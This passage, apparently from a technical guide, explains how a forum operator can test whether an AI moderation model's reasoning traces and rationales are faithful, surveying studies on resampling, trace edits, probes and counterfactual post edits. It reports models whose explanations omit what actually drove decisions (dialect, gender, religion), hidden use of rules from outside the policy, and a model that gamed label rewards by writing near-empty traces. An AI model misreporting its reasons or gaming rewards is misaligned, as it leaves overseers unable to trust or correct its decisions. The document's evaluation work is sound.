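A post-hoc trace can still give the real reason for a verdict. The forum's model may immediately identify the insult as a quotation, decide to allow the post for that reason, and then write the reason down. A trace can also determine the verdict but omit something that influenced the trace itself. The tests below measure only whether the verdict depends on the trace. Testing whether the stated reason is the real one requires editing the post.

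### Five ways to test a trace

Lanham and colleagues (2023) introduced several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut a model's reasoning traces short and inserted mistakes into them as it answered multiple-choice questions. Answers depended on the trace much more for some tasks than for others, and on most tasks larger models' answers depended on it less.

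The forum's operator could run five tests on the member's report:

1. Resample the trace. The model writes ten traces for the same post with some randomness, and a program compares the verdicts.
2. Cut the trace short. The operator keeps only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and makes the model give its verdict each time. Keeping nothing gives the verdict without a trace.
3. Insert an error. The operator replaces "the member quotes them" with "the member says them to another user" and lets the model continue.
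4. Swap in another post's trace. The model receives the member's report together with the trace it wrote for a real insult.
5. Predict the verdict from activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads. The operator trains a probe (a simple classifier) on the activations at the last token before the trace, then checks how often it predicts the final verdict on new posts.

| Test | Sign that the verdict depends on the trace | Why the sign can mislead |
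|---|---|---|
| Resample | Verdicts differ between traces | The final step may also be random |
| Cut short | The verdict changes with the length | The model may handle unfinished traces badly |
| Insert an error | The verdict changes to fit the error | The model may rarely make such errors itself |
| Swap | The verdict follows the other post's trace | The model may just copy the last sentence |
| Probe | The probe can't predict the verdict | The probe may be too simple |

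An unchanged verdict can also mislead, because the model may have read the inserted error and corrected it. For example, it may write "in fact, the member is quoting someone" and correctly allow the post. The operator should therefore let the model continue writing in one version of the test and require an immediate verdict in another. In the swap test, deleting any sentence that states a conclusion helps, because the model then has to use the reasons.

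Tests two to four require a model whose trace the operator can edit, and the fifth requires access to the model's activations. Operators can run all five on an open model hosted on their own hardware, such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) inserted hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of its reasoning traces and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Tutek and colleagues (2025) made models unlearn individual reasoning steps and checked whether the answers changed. These studies used questions with known answers, so their methods could be applied to moderation, but they don't provide error rates for it.

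### Resampled traces in guard models

The most direct evidence on moderation concerns GuardReasoner, a family of open guard models that write a reasoning trace before judging chatbot prompts and responses. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) resampled the traces of a text version and took a majority vote over the resulting verdicts, which changed the final verdict on 5.08% of inputs.

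Na also fitted a probe to the activations at the point where the model gives its verdict, then applied it to earlier points in the trace. The probe's average confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the trace and at the end. Na concludes that the model settles on its verdict before it writes the trace.

The probe doesn't fully support that conclusion. Its earliest reading comes from a token inside the trace, so the model had already begun to write. A flat average can also hide changes on individual inputs, because some may move towards "harmful" while others move away. And a probe may detect that a text is harmful without detecting what the model has decided. To tell these apart, an operator could look at posts that the model judges wrongly. If the probe predicts the model's wrong verdict on those posts before the trace begins, it is detecting the model's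 decision and not just the content.

A month later, Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested a 3-billion-parameter GuardReasoner model that also reads images. Na drew five reasoning traces for each input and calculated how often two of them led to different verdicts, which was 2.5% for text inputs and 7.8% for inputs with images. The length of a trace had almost no correlation (−0.03) with whether the verdict was correct.

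These low averages can conceal a group of very unstable items. If a model calls an item harmful in a share q of its traces, two random traces disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). An average disagreement of 2.5% could mean that every item has a q of about 1.3% or 98.7%, or that 95% of the items always get the same verdict and the other 5% have a q of 50%, since 0.05 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. By the same calculation, up to about 16% of the image inputs could have a q of 50%. An operator should therefore list the posts whose verdicts change, because they may all concern one exception.

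Both studies are by the same researcher and test models from one family. Neither cuts reasoning traces short, inserts errors into them or swaps them, so the evidence that these verdicts don't depend on the trace comes only from resampling and the probe.

### What a stable verdict can mean

Resampling compares verdicts from different traces and includes no verdict given without a trace. The rate of changed verdicts therefore can't measure how often reasoning overturns the model's first judgement, which is how Na uses it. Suppose a model would remove the member's report if it answered without a trace, but whenever it writes one, it recognises the quotation and allows the post. The verdict would never change between samples, even though the trace determines it completely.

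The verdict is also stable when a post is easy to judge. Every sensible trace about "You are a worthless idiot" will identify an insult aimed at a person. Ten traces may give the same true reason in different words, so replacing one with another would remove nothing the verdict depends on.

Data from Meta show how common easy items can be. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training models with rewards for good output. According to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, the researchers sampled several traces and verdicts for each of 677 training examples. The verdicts were all correct for 540 examples, all wrong for 76, and mixed for 61. The verdicts were therefore unanimous on 91% of the examples. Most of these were easy for the model, but it was wrong every time on 12% of them.

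The operator has to combine tests to distinguish these explanations. Suppose resampling the trace leaves the verdict unchanged on 960 of 1,000 posts, but asking for a verdict without a trace changes it on 60 of those 960. Resampling alone would have suggested that the trace matters for 40 posts, but it matters for at least 60 more. For the remaining 900, the operator can insert an error into the decisive sentence of the trace. If the verdict changes to match the error, the model can use the trace, even though it reaches the same verdict without one.

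Some indirect evidence suggests that guard models use their traces when they give a verdict. In the study of the image-reading guard, 99.8% of the probabilities for the verdict token were at or very near 0 or 1. Meta's researchers saw a similar pattern in their models and attributed it to the trace, which often already contains the conclusion. If the model copies that conclusion, replacing the trace with one that concludes the opposite would probably reverse the verdict. That reversal would still be compatible with Na's account, because an earlier judgement may have produced the conclusion in the original trace.

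The guard's use of images is equally ambiguous. When it gave its verdict, about 6% of its attention (the weight it puts on each part of its input) went to the image. An even spread would have put 47% there. Na suggests that the guard makes little use of the image, but it may have drawn on it earlier, while writing the trace, and then relied on its own description. Inserting an error into that description would test whether the verdict depends on it.

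### Traces that contradict the verdict

When a trace's conclusion contradicts the verdict, the trace did not determine the verdict in the way a reader would expect. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this failure. In under-enforcement, the model identifies a harmful risk in its trace but returns "safe". In over-enforcement, it explains why the text is acceptable but returns "unsafe". On the forum, if the model identified an insult under R2 in its trace but returned "allow", that would be under-enforcement, and the insult would stay up.

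Wang and colleagues found both failures in a model they had trained on ordinary traces, then reduced them in two stages. First, they had DeepSeek-R1 write a trace for each training example, given the safety policy and the correct label. They kept only traces that scored well on whether they applied the policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from them. Second, they located the attention heads (small components of the model) most involved in writing the trace and in giving the verdict. They then trained the model to keep the relation between the activations of these two sets of heads close to that in its most consistent examples.

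The table shows a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's results on chatbot prompts. A language model scored consistency from 1 to 10.

| Training | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 8.02 |
| Selected traces only | 81.1% | 9.11 |
| Both stages | 81.6% | 9.39 |

Most of the improvement came from training on selected traces. The second stage added only 0.28 to the consistency score. Wang and colleagues report two scores for the same untrained model, from separate comparisons, that differ by more than that (8.02 and 8.39). A more consistent model is also not always more accurate. Another training method, which teaches a model to prefer better outputs over worse ones, scored higher on consistency (9.65) but lower on F1 (80.7%).

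The consistency score is also biased, because the scoring model is instructed to deduct points when a trace omits a type of harm or gets the context wrong. These are errors of judgement, not contradictions between the trace and the verdict, so a model that becomes more accurate will tend to gain consistency points even if the link between its trace and verdict stays the same.

Agreement between two texts doesn't show that one caused the other. A model that decides first and then writes a justification that fits the verdict would still get a perfect consistency score. Wang and colleagues' second stage addresses the internal connection between reasoning and verdict, but they don't report whether the trained model's verdict changes when someone alters its reasoning trace.

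ARBITER, a guard model by Islam and colleagues, writes an argument that a prompt is safe, then an argument that it is unsafe, and then a comparison of the two. It gives the winner in one word before the final label. Two people read the traces for 200 prompts, half of them safe. One judged that the comparison agreed with the final label in 85.5% of cases, and the other in 85.0%. The two readers agreed with each other on 97.5%.

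ARBITER has only 40 tokens for the comparison, so in some of the other 15% of cases it may have run out of space before choosing a side, rather than contradicted itself. The readers' figures also suggest that the label depends on more than the written comparison. The comparison favoured the correct label in about 80% of cases, while the error rates on the full test set imply that the final label would be right in about 86% of a balanced sample.

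Checking only ARBITER's one-word winner would have missed all this, because that word matched the final label in 99.5% of cases. If a model is asked to end its trace with a rule code, an operator can easily compare that code with the record, but a person still has to read a sample of traces to check whether the reasoning supports the code.

### Rules from outside the policy

A trace can agree with the verdict and still apply the wrong policy. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI warns that the model's traces can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given, but doesn't say how often this happens. On the forum, such a trace might state that the service forbids attacks on protected groups, although R1 to R3 contain no such rule.

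The warning follows from OpenAI's decision not to directly train these models' reasoning traces to look a certain way, because it considers an honest view of their reasoning important. Without that training, a trace is less likely to hide a rule that the model learned elsewhere. If a rule from outside the operator's policy appears in the trace, it may therefore be a useful sign that the model is applying that rule.

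A foreign rule, meaning one that appears in the reasoning but not in the policy, may have had no effect on the verdict. To test this, the operator can delete the sentence containing the rule, ask for the verdict again, and compare the result with a control where an irrelevant sentence is deleted instead. If the verdict changes only in the first case, the foreign rule affected it. If it doesn't change, the model may still have used the rule without needing the written sentence, so the operator should also run the policy edits described earlier. A program can find some foreign rules by searching traces for rule codes that aren't in the policy, but a person has to read the traces to find paraphrased ones.

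### Whether writing a trace makes verdicts more accurate

A trace that doesn't explain the verdict could still be useful if it improved the decision. To test this, Na trained the same model twice on the same 127,465 examples, once to write a trace and a verdict and once to write only the verdict. Islam and colleagues made a similar comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and also tried a different training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The table gives F1 in percent. For Islam and colleagues' model, it shows results on the tests that match the training data.

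| Model and training data | Verdict only | Trace, usual loss | Trace, changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GuardReasoner data | 81.4 | 81.4 | – |
| T5-base, GuardReasoner data | 80.0 | 73.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AEGIS2.0 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 87.4 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ToxicChat | 81.3 | 52.6 | 83.3 |

With the usual loss, the trace didn't measurably improve any model in the table. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the unrounded scores were 81.35% with the trace and 81.42% without it. Each score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points, so the comparison can't rule out a true difference of about one point in either direction. Na extends the conclusion to models of 3 billion parameters, but the evidence at that size comes from a comparison with a different kind of model, not from training the same model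 with and without the trace.

LeanGuard, a small label-only model that Na trained on the same data, scored 82.9% with about a hundredth of the computation. A guard model can therefore do well on these tests without writing a reasoning trace. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trace, because LeanGuard also has a different architecture and more recent pretraining.

The changed loss makes the results harder to interpret. The usual loss averages the error over every token in the output, so a one-token label contributes very little when the trace has a hundred tokens. Islam and colleagues calculated the error separately for each part of the output and added the results, which gave the label much more weight. Training with this loss and simple traces beat the label-only model in 7 of 9 comparisons, including tests on unfamiliar data.

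Part of the apparent harm from reasoning may therefore come from the usual way of training. Na's models that wrote traces probably had the same problem, since their loss also covered the full output. But Islam and colleagues didn't test the changed loss on a model that wrote only the final record, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the trace and how much from the changed loss.

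The image-reading GuardReasoner, which writes its reasoning before its verdict, scored 78.7% on prompts, compared with 75.9% for ResponseGuard, a label-only guard that Na built. On chatbot responses, ResponseGuard scored 77.3% and GuardReasoner 76.6%. Most of the gap on prompts came from images, and on text prompts the two were within about a point. The guards have different base models and sizes, so the reasoning may not explain either difference. It does explain why GuardReasoner took about 10 seconds to reach a verdict, while ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds.

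A trace can also make confidence less useful. Once a model has written its conclusion, it gives the matching verdict a probability near 1, and the operator has few intermediate values to use as thresholds. When Na limited false alarms to 1% of harmless inputs, LeanGuard still caught 44.8% of harmful ones, but the text version of GuardReasoner caught only 10.1%. Meta's researchers reduced this problem by averaging the probability over N sampled traces:

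P(y | x) ≈ (1 / N) × Σ P(y | x, rᵢ)

If three of four traces lead firmly to removal and one leads to leaving the post up, the average is about 0.75. The benefit levelled off after about four traces. The operator can use the same samples for the resampling test, although each additional trace adds to the cost.

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim, in its guide to gpt-oss-safeguard, that the model reasons more carefully when it has to give a rationale, but they don't refute it. The model reads the request for a rationale in the prompt before writing its trace, so the request could change how it reasons. OpenAI also argues that reasoning helps its models apply newly written policies, whereas Na's benchmarks test fixed ideas of harm. Na expects a trace to be more useful when a decision requires several steps or combines several rules, as E1 and R2 do.

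Tests with written rules are also inconclusive. More reasoning effort did not significantly help GPT-5.2 cite Reddit rules, and turning reasoning on in GMP raised one model's score and lowered another's. OpenAI's published comparison can't show whether reasoning helps because it includes no version of gpt-oss-safeguard that answers without reasoning. An operator can test the guide's claim directly by running the same posts in both the binary and rationale formats and comparing the decisions with the answer key. Longer traces alone would not show that the model had reasoned more carefully.

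### Rewarding traces that follow the policy

Developers can also train a model to write better traces. Meta's researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. PPC Land reports that they first rewarded the model mainly for correct labels, and it learned to earn the reward without explaining anything. Its traces shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became almost empty.

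The shorter traces also contained fewer factual errors, but largely because they contained fewer statements. The researchers found that the model increasingly wrote rationales to fit the correct labels and had not become better at basing its reasoning on the content.

To counter this, they combined four equally weighted rewards: for giving the correct label, using the required format, keeping the trace within a target length, and meeting a rubric. The rubric covers whether the trace follows the instructions, agrees with the policy and applies the criteria for the task. Either a language model or people can grade the trace against it. The length reward raised F1 by 7% on one model. The rubric reward raised F1 by 12% on one task and improved a combined measure of precision and recall by 4% on another.

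These gains show that the rewards helped the model classify content, but not that the model used its traces to do so. The grader scores only the text, so a trace that determined the verdict gets the same score as an equally good one written after the model had decided. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of explanations therefore applies to the rubric too.

Rubric training may even remove useful warnings. A model that loses points for mentioning a rule from outside the supplied policy can improve its score by applying only the policy, or by still applying the outside rule without mentioning it. Rewarding correct labels discourages this hidden use of the outside rule when the rule and the policy give different verdicts, but not when they agree. The operator can tell which the model is doing by editing the policy so that the verdicts differ, then checking which one the model gives.

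Reinforcement learning also made the verdicts more consistent. In a model already trained on labelled examples, it raised the share of correct single answers from 72% to 82%, while the share of items on which at least half of 32 answers were correct rose from 77% to 83%. After such training, resampling will tend to change fewer verdicts, whether or not the model relies more on its reasoning traces.

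In one of Meta's prompt designs, the model gives an initial label, checks specific conditions, and then gives a final label. This makes part of the test easy, because the operator can count how often the final label differs from the first and how often the change corrects an error. If the label never changes, the checks haven't altered any decision, though they may still be useful to a reviewer.

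An operator would have to run the same interventions before and after rubric training to find out whether training made the verdict depend more on the trace. Suppose accuracy rises from 75% to 85%. If the trained model still reaches 84% without its trace, nearly all of the improvement comes from better immediate judgement. If accuracy without the trace drops to 74%, the model needs the trace to reach its better verdicts. The operator would then insert errors into the decisive sentences to check that the verdict depends on the stated reasons and not only on the extra computation that writing them allows.

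## Testing whether the stated reasons match what influenced the decision

A rationale written after a decision can't have influenced it, but it may still accurately describe what did. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether it is accurate. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) reports a survey in which 2,400 people judged GPT-3's explanations of hateful and harmless content. They rated the explanations fluent, informative and persuasive, but persuasive explanations could lead them to misjudge whether the content was hateful.

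Changing the post is a better test, because policy edits and trace interventions leave the post as it is and so can't show which of its features mattered. If changing one feature alters the decision, that feature influenced the decision, and a complete rationale should mention it.

Tests of this kind for language models go back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence that could justify either answer. The models could then cite that evidence to explain a choice that depended on a stereotype. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman who had applied for a nursing job, and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the other candidate, now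 the woman, in 70%. The explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

### Changing one feature of a post

Suppose one member of the invented forum writes to another, "You are so dumb, you don't know anything about bikes." The model allows it as friendly teasing. The operator then rewrites the post in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own regular grammar: "You so dumb, you don't know nothing about bikes." The insult, its target and the subject are the same. This time the model removes the post under R2, the rule against insults, and gives the rationale "The post insults another member."

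R2 applies equally to both versions, so it can't explain why the model removed only one. If repeated runs give the same result, the dialect changed the decision. The rationale is then unfaithful because it doesn't mention the dialect, even though the post does contain an insult. The operator can also test the effect of the speaker's group by starting one version with "Speaking as a Christian" and the other with "Speaking as a Muslim".

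| Decision | Rationale | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Cites the feature | The rationale discloses the influence, which may still violate the policy |
| Changes | Omits the feature | The rationale is unfaithful |
| Stays the same | Omits the feature | This edit shows no influence |
| Stays the same | Cites the feature | The feature may not have mattered, or another reason may have been enough |

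A single pair proves little because the model may change its decision at random. With many pairs, the operator can count those in which the model removes only the AAVE version (b) and those in which it removes only the standard English version (c). For n pairs:

- net effect = (b − c) / n
- McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)
- mention rate = changed pairs in which a rationale cites the dialect / (b + c)

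If dialect has no effect, b and c should be about equal, and McNemar's statistic will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose that in 400 pairs the model removes only the AAVE version 40 times (b) and only the standard version 16 times (c). The net effect is 6 percentage points, and the statistic is 24² / 56 = 10.3. If the model mentions dialect in its rationales for 2 of the 56 pairs with different decisions, the mention rate is 4%.

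In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use these measures to find "unverbalized biases", features that have a significant effect but that the model cites in no more than 30% of the changed pairs. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions rather than moderation, and examined reasoning traces rather than short rationales. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names without citing these features. The effects were mostly 3 to 5 points.

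Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, but its reasoning never cited religion. In one version, it called the applicant's debt an insurmountable concern, and in the other it said good credit outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

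Each version received only one response, so many of the changed decisions behind that mention rate may be due to chance. The reported p-value implies that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If chance caused about 130 changes in each direction, religion accounts for only about 90. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the changed cases, or about 44. Even if all 44 were among the 90, Claude would have omitted religion in about half of the cases where it mattered. The finding of omission therefore holds, but the true mention rate could be well above the 30% threshold.

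Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on biases they had planted. They instructed a Gemma model to favour or disfavour a feature, and to either hide or state this in its reasoning. The method found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all the stated ones.

### Results on toxic and hateful text

Dialect has long affected moderation models. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes 2019 research in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English.

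Newer models show the same tendency. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in both standard English and AAVE and asked 19 models whether each was toxic. Eighteen models labeled the AAVE versions toxic more often, and the average gap was 9.1 percentage points. The experiment covers only the first half of the test because it measured labels, not whether a rationale mentioned the dialect. Twenty pairs are also too few to show which kinds of message are most affected.

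Törnberg also shows why an operator can't replace a dialect test with a name test. All 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as more hireable than people with White-associated names, but rated the AAVE speaker as less hireable.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, carry out both halves of the test on hate speech, although they change the group under attack and not the speaker's. They used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a published test suite, and filled each with seven groups, such as women, Muslims and immigrants. Four models returned a label, a confidence and a rationale for every sentence in JSON. For each group, the researchers calculated excess error:

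excess error = error rate for the group − average error rate for the other six groups on the same templates

All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 0.95, so they would have passed an ordinary test. But on the 325 hateful templates, Hy4 Preview missed statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Changing only the group altered Hy4's decision on 10.5% of these templates and MiniMax M3.1 Flash's on 0.9%, so the problem depends heavily on the model.

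The rationales also changed with the group named. Models described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but described the same wording about other groups as an attack on a protected group. Hy4's rationales showed this contrast in 22 of 30 missed templates, and DeepSeek's in 9 of 16.

A moderator who read only Hy4's rationale for the version about women would conclude that the words "like you" were the reason Hy4 didn't flag the post. But the versions that Hy4 flagged also contained those words, so the words can't explain the different labels. The rationale may still correctly describe the last step. The group may have changed how Hy4 interpreted the sentence, and that interpretation may have determined the label. In that case, the rationale includes the interpretation but not what produced it. Wang and Song treat rationales as the models' stated criteria,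 not as accounts of their internal processes.

Some rationales mentioned gender but still described the remark as a personal matter. A program that searched for the word "gender" would wrongly count these as disclosing the influence. The operator should count a feature as cited only if the rationale gives it as a reason for the decision. Wang and Song used fixed search patterns to classify the rationales, so some of their counts may be wrong.

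Putting HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt didn't close the gap for women, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. It also made one model miss more attacks on immigrants, whom the definition doesn't list. An operator can't assume that a model will treat a group equally because the policy names it.

### Comparing each feature's effect with how often the model cites it

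The tests so far examine one feature at a time. Matton and colleagues compare all the main features of a text, which they call concepts, using three quantities. Let x be the text, C a concept in it and Y the model's answer:

- causal effect: CE(x, C) = average over alternative values c′ of D(P(Y | x with c′) ‖ P(Y | x))
- explanation-implied effect: EE(x, C) = average over all values c of P(explanation cites C | x with c)
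- faithfulness: F(x) = Pearson correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in x

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. For a choice between removing and allowing a post, if an edit changes the probability of removal from p to p′, then

D = p′ × ln(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) × ln((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

Suppose the forum's model removes the AAVE version of the bike post in 90% of runs. The table gives invented results for three edits.

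| Concept changed | Removed after the edit | Causal effect | Share of rationales citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insult | 10% | 1.76 | 100% |
| The dialect | 60% | 0.31 | 0% |
| The subject (bikes) | 90% | 0 | 10% |

The correlation is high, at 0.97, even though the rationales never mention dialect, which raised the removal rate by 30 points. It stays high because the insult has a large effect and the rationales cite it reliably. This is probably common in moderation, where one obvious reason often dominates. The operator should publish the table along with the correlation so that readers can see which concepts the rationales omit.

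Matton and colleagues tested three older models on question answering rather than moderation. They took 30 questions from BBQ, which tests social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. They collected 50 answers to each version of a question.

| Model | Faithfulness on BBQ | Faithfulness on MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

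The ranking is uncertain because the 90% intervals on BBQ overlap, running from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. The individual questions are more informative. In one, GPT-4o had to choose whether a rich man or a low-income man at a bake sale was "generally incompetent". It nearly always answered that it couldn't tell, saying the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it frequently chose the one who had asked for help. Wealth had by far the largest effect (0.64), but the explanations never mentioned it and always cited the men's tasks, which had almost no effect (0.03).

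Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which makes a model avoid judgements when a question mentions a social group. Similarly, a moderation model might remove a post more readily because it names a religion, then cite the post's tone as the reason.

### Predicting decisions from the rationale

An explanation can also be tested by its usefulness. If a rationale states the model's real criteria, a reader should be able to use it to predict decisions on similar posts. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have a second model make these predictions. It sees the original case, the first model's answer and an altered case. It then predicts the first model's answer to the altered case twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

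NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means the explanations eliminate all prediction errors, 0 means they don't help, and a negative value means they make the predictions less accurate. Suppose the second model correctly predicts 140 of 200 forum decisions without explanations and 158 with them. Accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, so NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30.

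The forum's model allows reports of abuse only if they contain the word "moderator", but its rationale is that the member quotes an insult to report it. From that rationale, the second model would predict that a version with "Can someone look at this?" is also acceptable. The forum's model would remove that version because it lacks the word "moderator", and the wrong prediction would lower the score.

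Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. None of the seven tasks involved moderation. Six used records from areas such as medicine, employment and banking, and the seventh used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. The second case in each pair was a real entry that differed from the first in at most two features.

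Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The gain was largest on diabetes cases (42.8% on average) and smallest on moral dilemmas (6.0%). Moderation also often involves contested judgements, so the dilemma result may be the better guide to moderation, though this is an inference.

Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The substitutes achieved an NSG of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. About nine-tenths of the gain therefore requires only a reasonable basis for the answer, which another model can supply, and not a model's knowledge of itself. The remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points are evidence that a model's explanation contains information specific to that model. Operators who run this test should include the same substitution, or they may mistake generally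 sensible rationales for faithful ones.

Explanations that do well on average can also mislead in individual cases. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it swerved into the men.

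This test is harder to apply to moderation because most posts are easy to judge. A predicting model may already be right on 95% of them without a rationale. The denominator is then 0.05, so a few lucky predictions can change the score a lot. The operator should use altered posts near the boundary of a rule, where a rationale can improve the model's predictions more.

### When different groups receive different explanations

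A service can make the same decision about two members and still give one a worse explanation. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) studied this in hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. Five models explained decisions in 80 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the person's name or another demographic cue. The two explanations in a pair differed by an average of 30 words, and all eight measures of length, tone, certainty and wording showed statistically significant differences.

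The significance tests are weaker than they look because they test whether the absolute difference between two explanations is greater than zero, which it nearly always is for any two texts of this kind. Two names from the same group would probably also produce explanations of different lengths. Without such pairs as a control, a test can't show that the difference is due to the group.

The signed differences are more useful, because random variation should favour neither group. Explanations for women averaged 17 words longer than those for men. In 62% of pairs, explanations gave fewer distinct reasons for people with Muslim names than for people with Christian names, but that comparison is based on only eight scenarios.

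One of Veldanda's measures is called the Explanation Faithfulness Proxy. The model justifies a decision, then justifies the opposite decision in the same scenario, and the proxy measures how much the two texts differ:

EFP = 1 − cosine similarity of the two explanations

Veldanda cautions that the measure is a heuristic proxy, not direct evidence of faithfulness. A small difference in EFP between groups could mean that explanations follow the decision equally well for everyone, or that they are equally generic for everyone. Telling models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well for all groups, reduced the difference by 78% to 95%, but it may only have made the explanations more uniform.

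The study's prompts also state the decision, so the models were justifying outcomes they hadn't chosen. That design can reveal unequal treatment in the explanations but can't show whether an explanation states what caused a model's own decision. As a separate check, the forum's operator could compare the length and detail of the rationales when the model removes both dialect versions.

### Objections to these tests

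Some researchers doubt that tests based on edited inputs can measure faithfulness in language models at all. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the tests rest on three assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg had identified for earlier systems and which fail here:

- The same reasoning gives the same answer. Language models can answer identical prompts differently.
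- Similar inputs lead to similar decisions if the reasoning is similar. A change as small as a comma can alter a model's answer.
- Each part of the input contributes independently. A model may ignore the part that the tester removed and rely on what it learned in training. It may also react to the unnatural wording of an edited text.

They add that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, and that asking for an explanation can change the answer.

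Better experimental design can rule out many other explanations for a changed decision. Repeated runs on the same post measure how often the decision changes by chance, and unrelated edits measure sensitivity to wording. If swapping "bikes" for "cars" changes as many decisions as changing the dialect, the operator has no evidence that dialect itself influences decisions. The operator can also request a rationale in every run, so that its effect on the decision is the same for the original and edited posts.

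The third assumption is harder to work around. Suppose a post contains both a threat and an insult, and the rationale cites the insult. Deleting the insult doesn't change the decision, because the threat alone is enough to remove the post, but the insult may still have influenced the original decision. The operator can delete the threat first and then test the insult, but can't do this for every combination of features. A changed decision is therefore much better evidence that the cited feature mattered than an unchanged decision is that it didn't.

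Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, point out that much toxic language works by implication, so there is no single word to edit, and meaningful altered versions are hard to write. They instead leave the text unchanged and test whether a model is consistent with the reasons it gave. They had three Llama models and one Ministral model explain their judgements on five toxicity datasets, then asked the models whether those reasons were enough to support the judgements.

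In most tests, Llama 3.3 70B's answers supported its full list of reasons for more than 90% of the texts. Llama 3.1 8B labeled its reasons sufficient for about 40% to 60% of texts, yet generated more reasons at least 80% of the time. Even the 70B model scored only 0.06 to 0.14, where 1 is best, when asked whether one reason was enough to call a text toxic.

This shows that the models' stated reasons are often unstable, but Mothilal and colleagues measure consistency rather than faithfulness, so a model whose answers always agreed with an invented reason would score well. They also assume that one toxic element is enough to justify the label, which suits a rule like R2 but not a policy that requires several signs of spam.

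Mayne and colleagues answer the general scepticism most directly. They avoided unnatural edits by taking altered cases from real data, and they measured how much randomness limited the score. For Gemma 3 27B, a perfect predictor could have reached an NSG of 91.0%, but the explanations reached 34.9%, so randomness accounts for little of the shortfall. The models' small advantage in explaining themselves also counts against the claim that they have no access to their own processes.

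The two positions are compatible on the main practical point, since explanations can contain usable information on average even though any particular one may be false. Herrewijnen and colleagues see value in explanations as arguments that people can assess, but hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. They don't discuss prediction tests, so their objections don't settle whether Mayne and colleagues' measure is valid.

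### A protocol for moderation

None of the published studies covered here applies all three tests to moderation records, so an operator has to run them on its own system. The content-edit test is the best one to start with because it needs only the model, some posts and human readers.

**Choosing the features.** The operator should change features that the policy treats as irrelevant, such as the speaker's dialect, the speaker's group or the group under attack. People may overlook other irrelevant features. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 inputs for each task and propose features to test, which led them to find that two models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. A model moderating a forum could easily favour formal posts in the same way.

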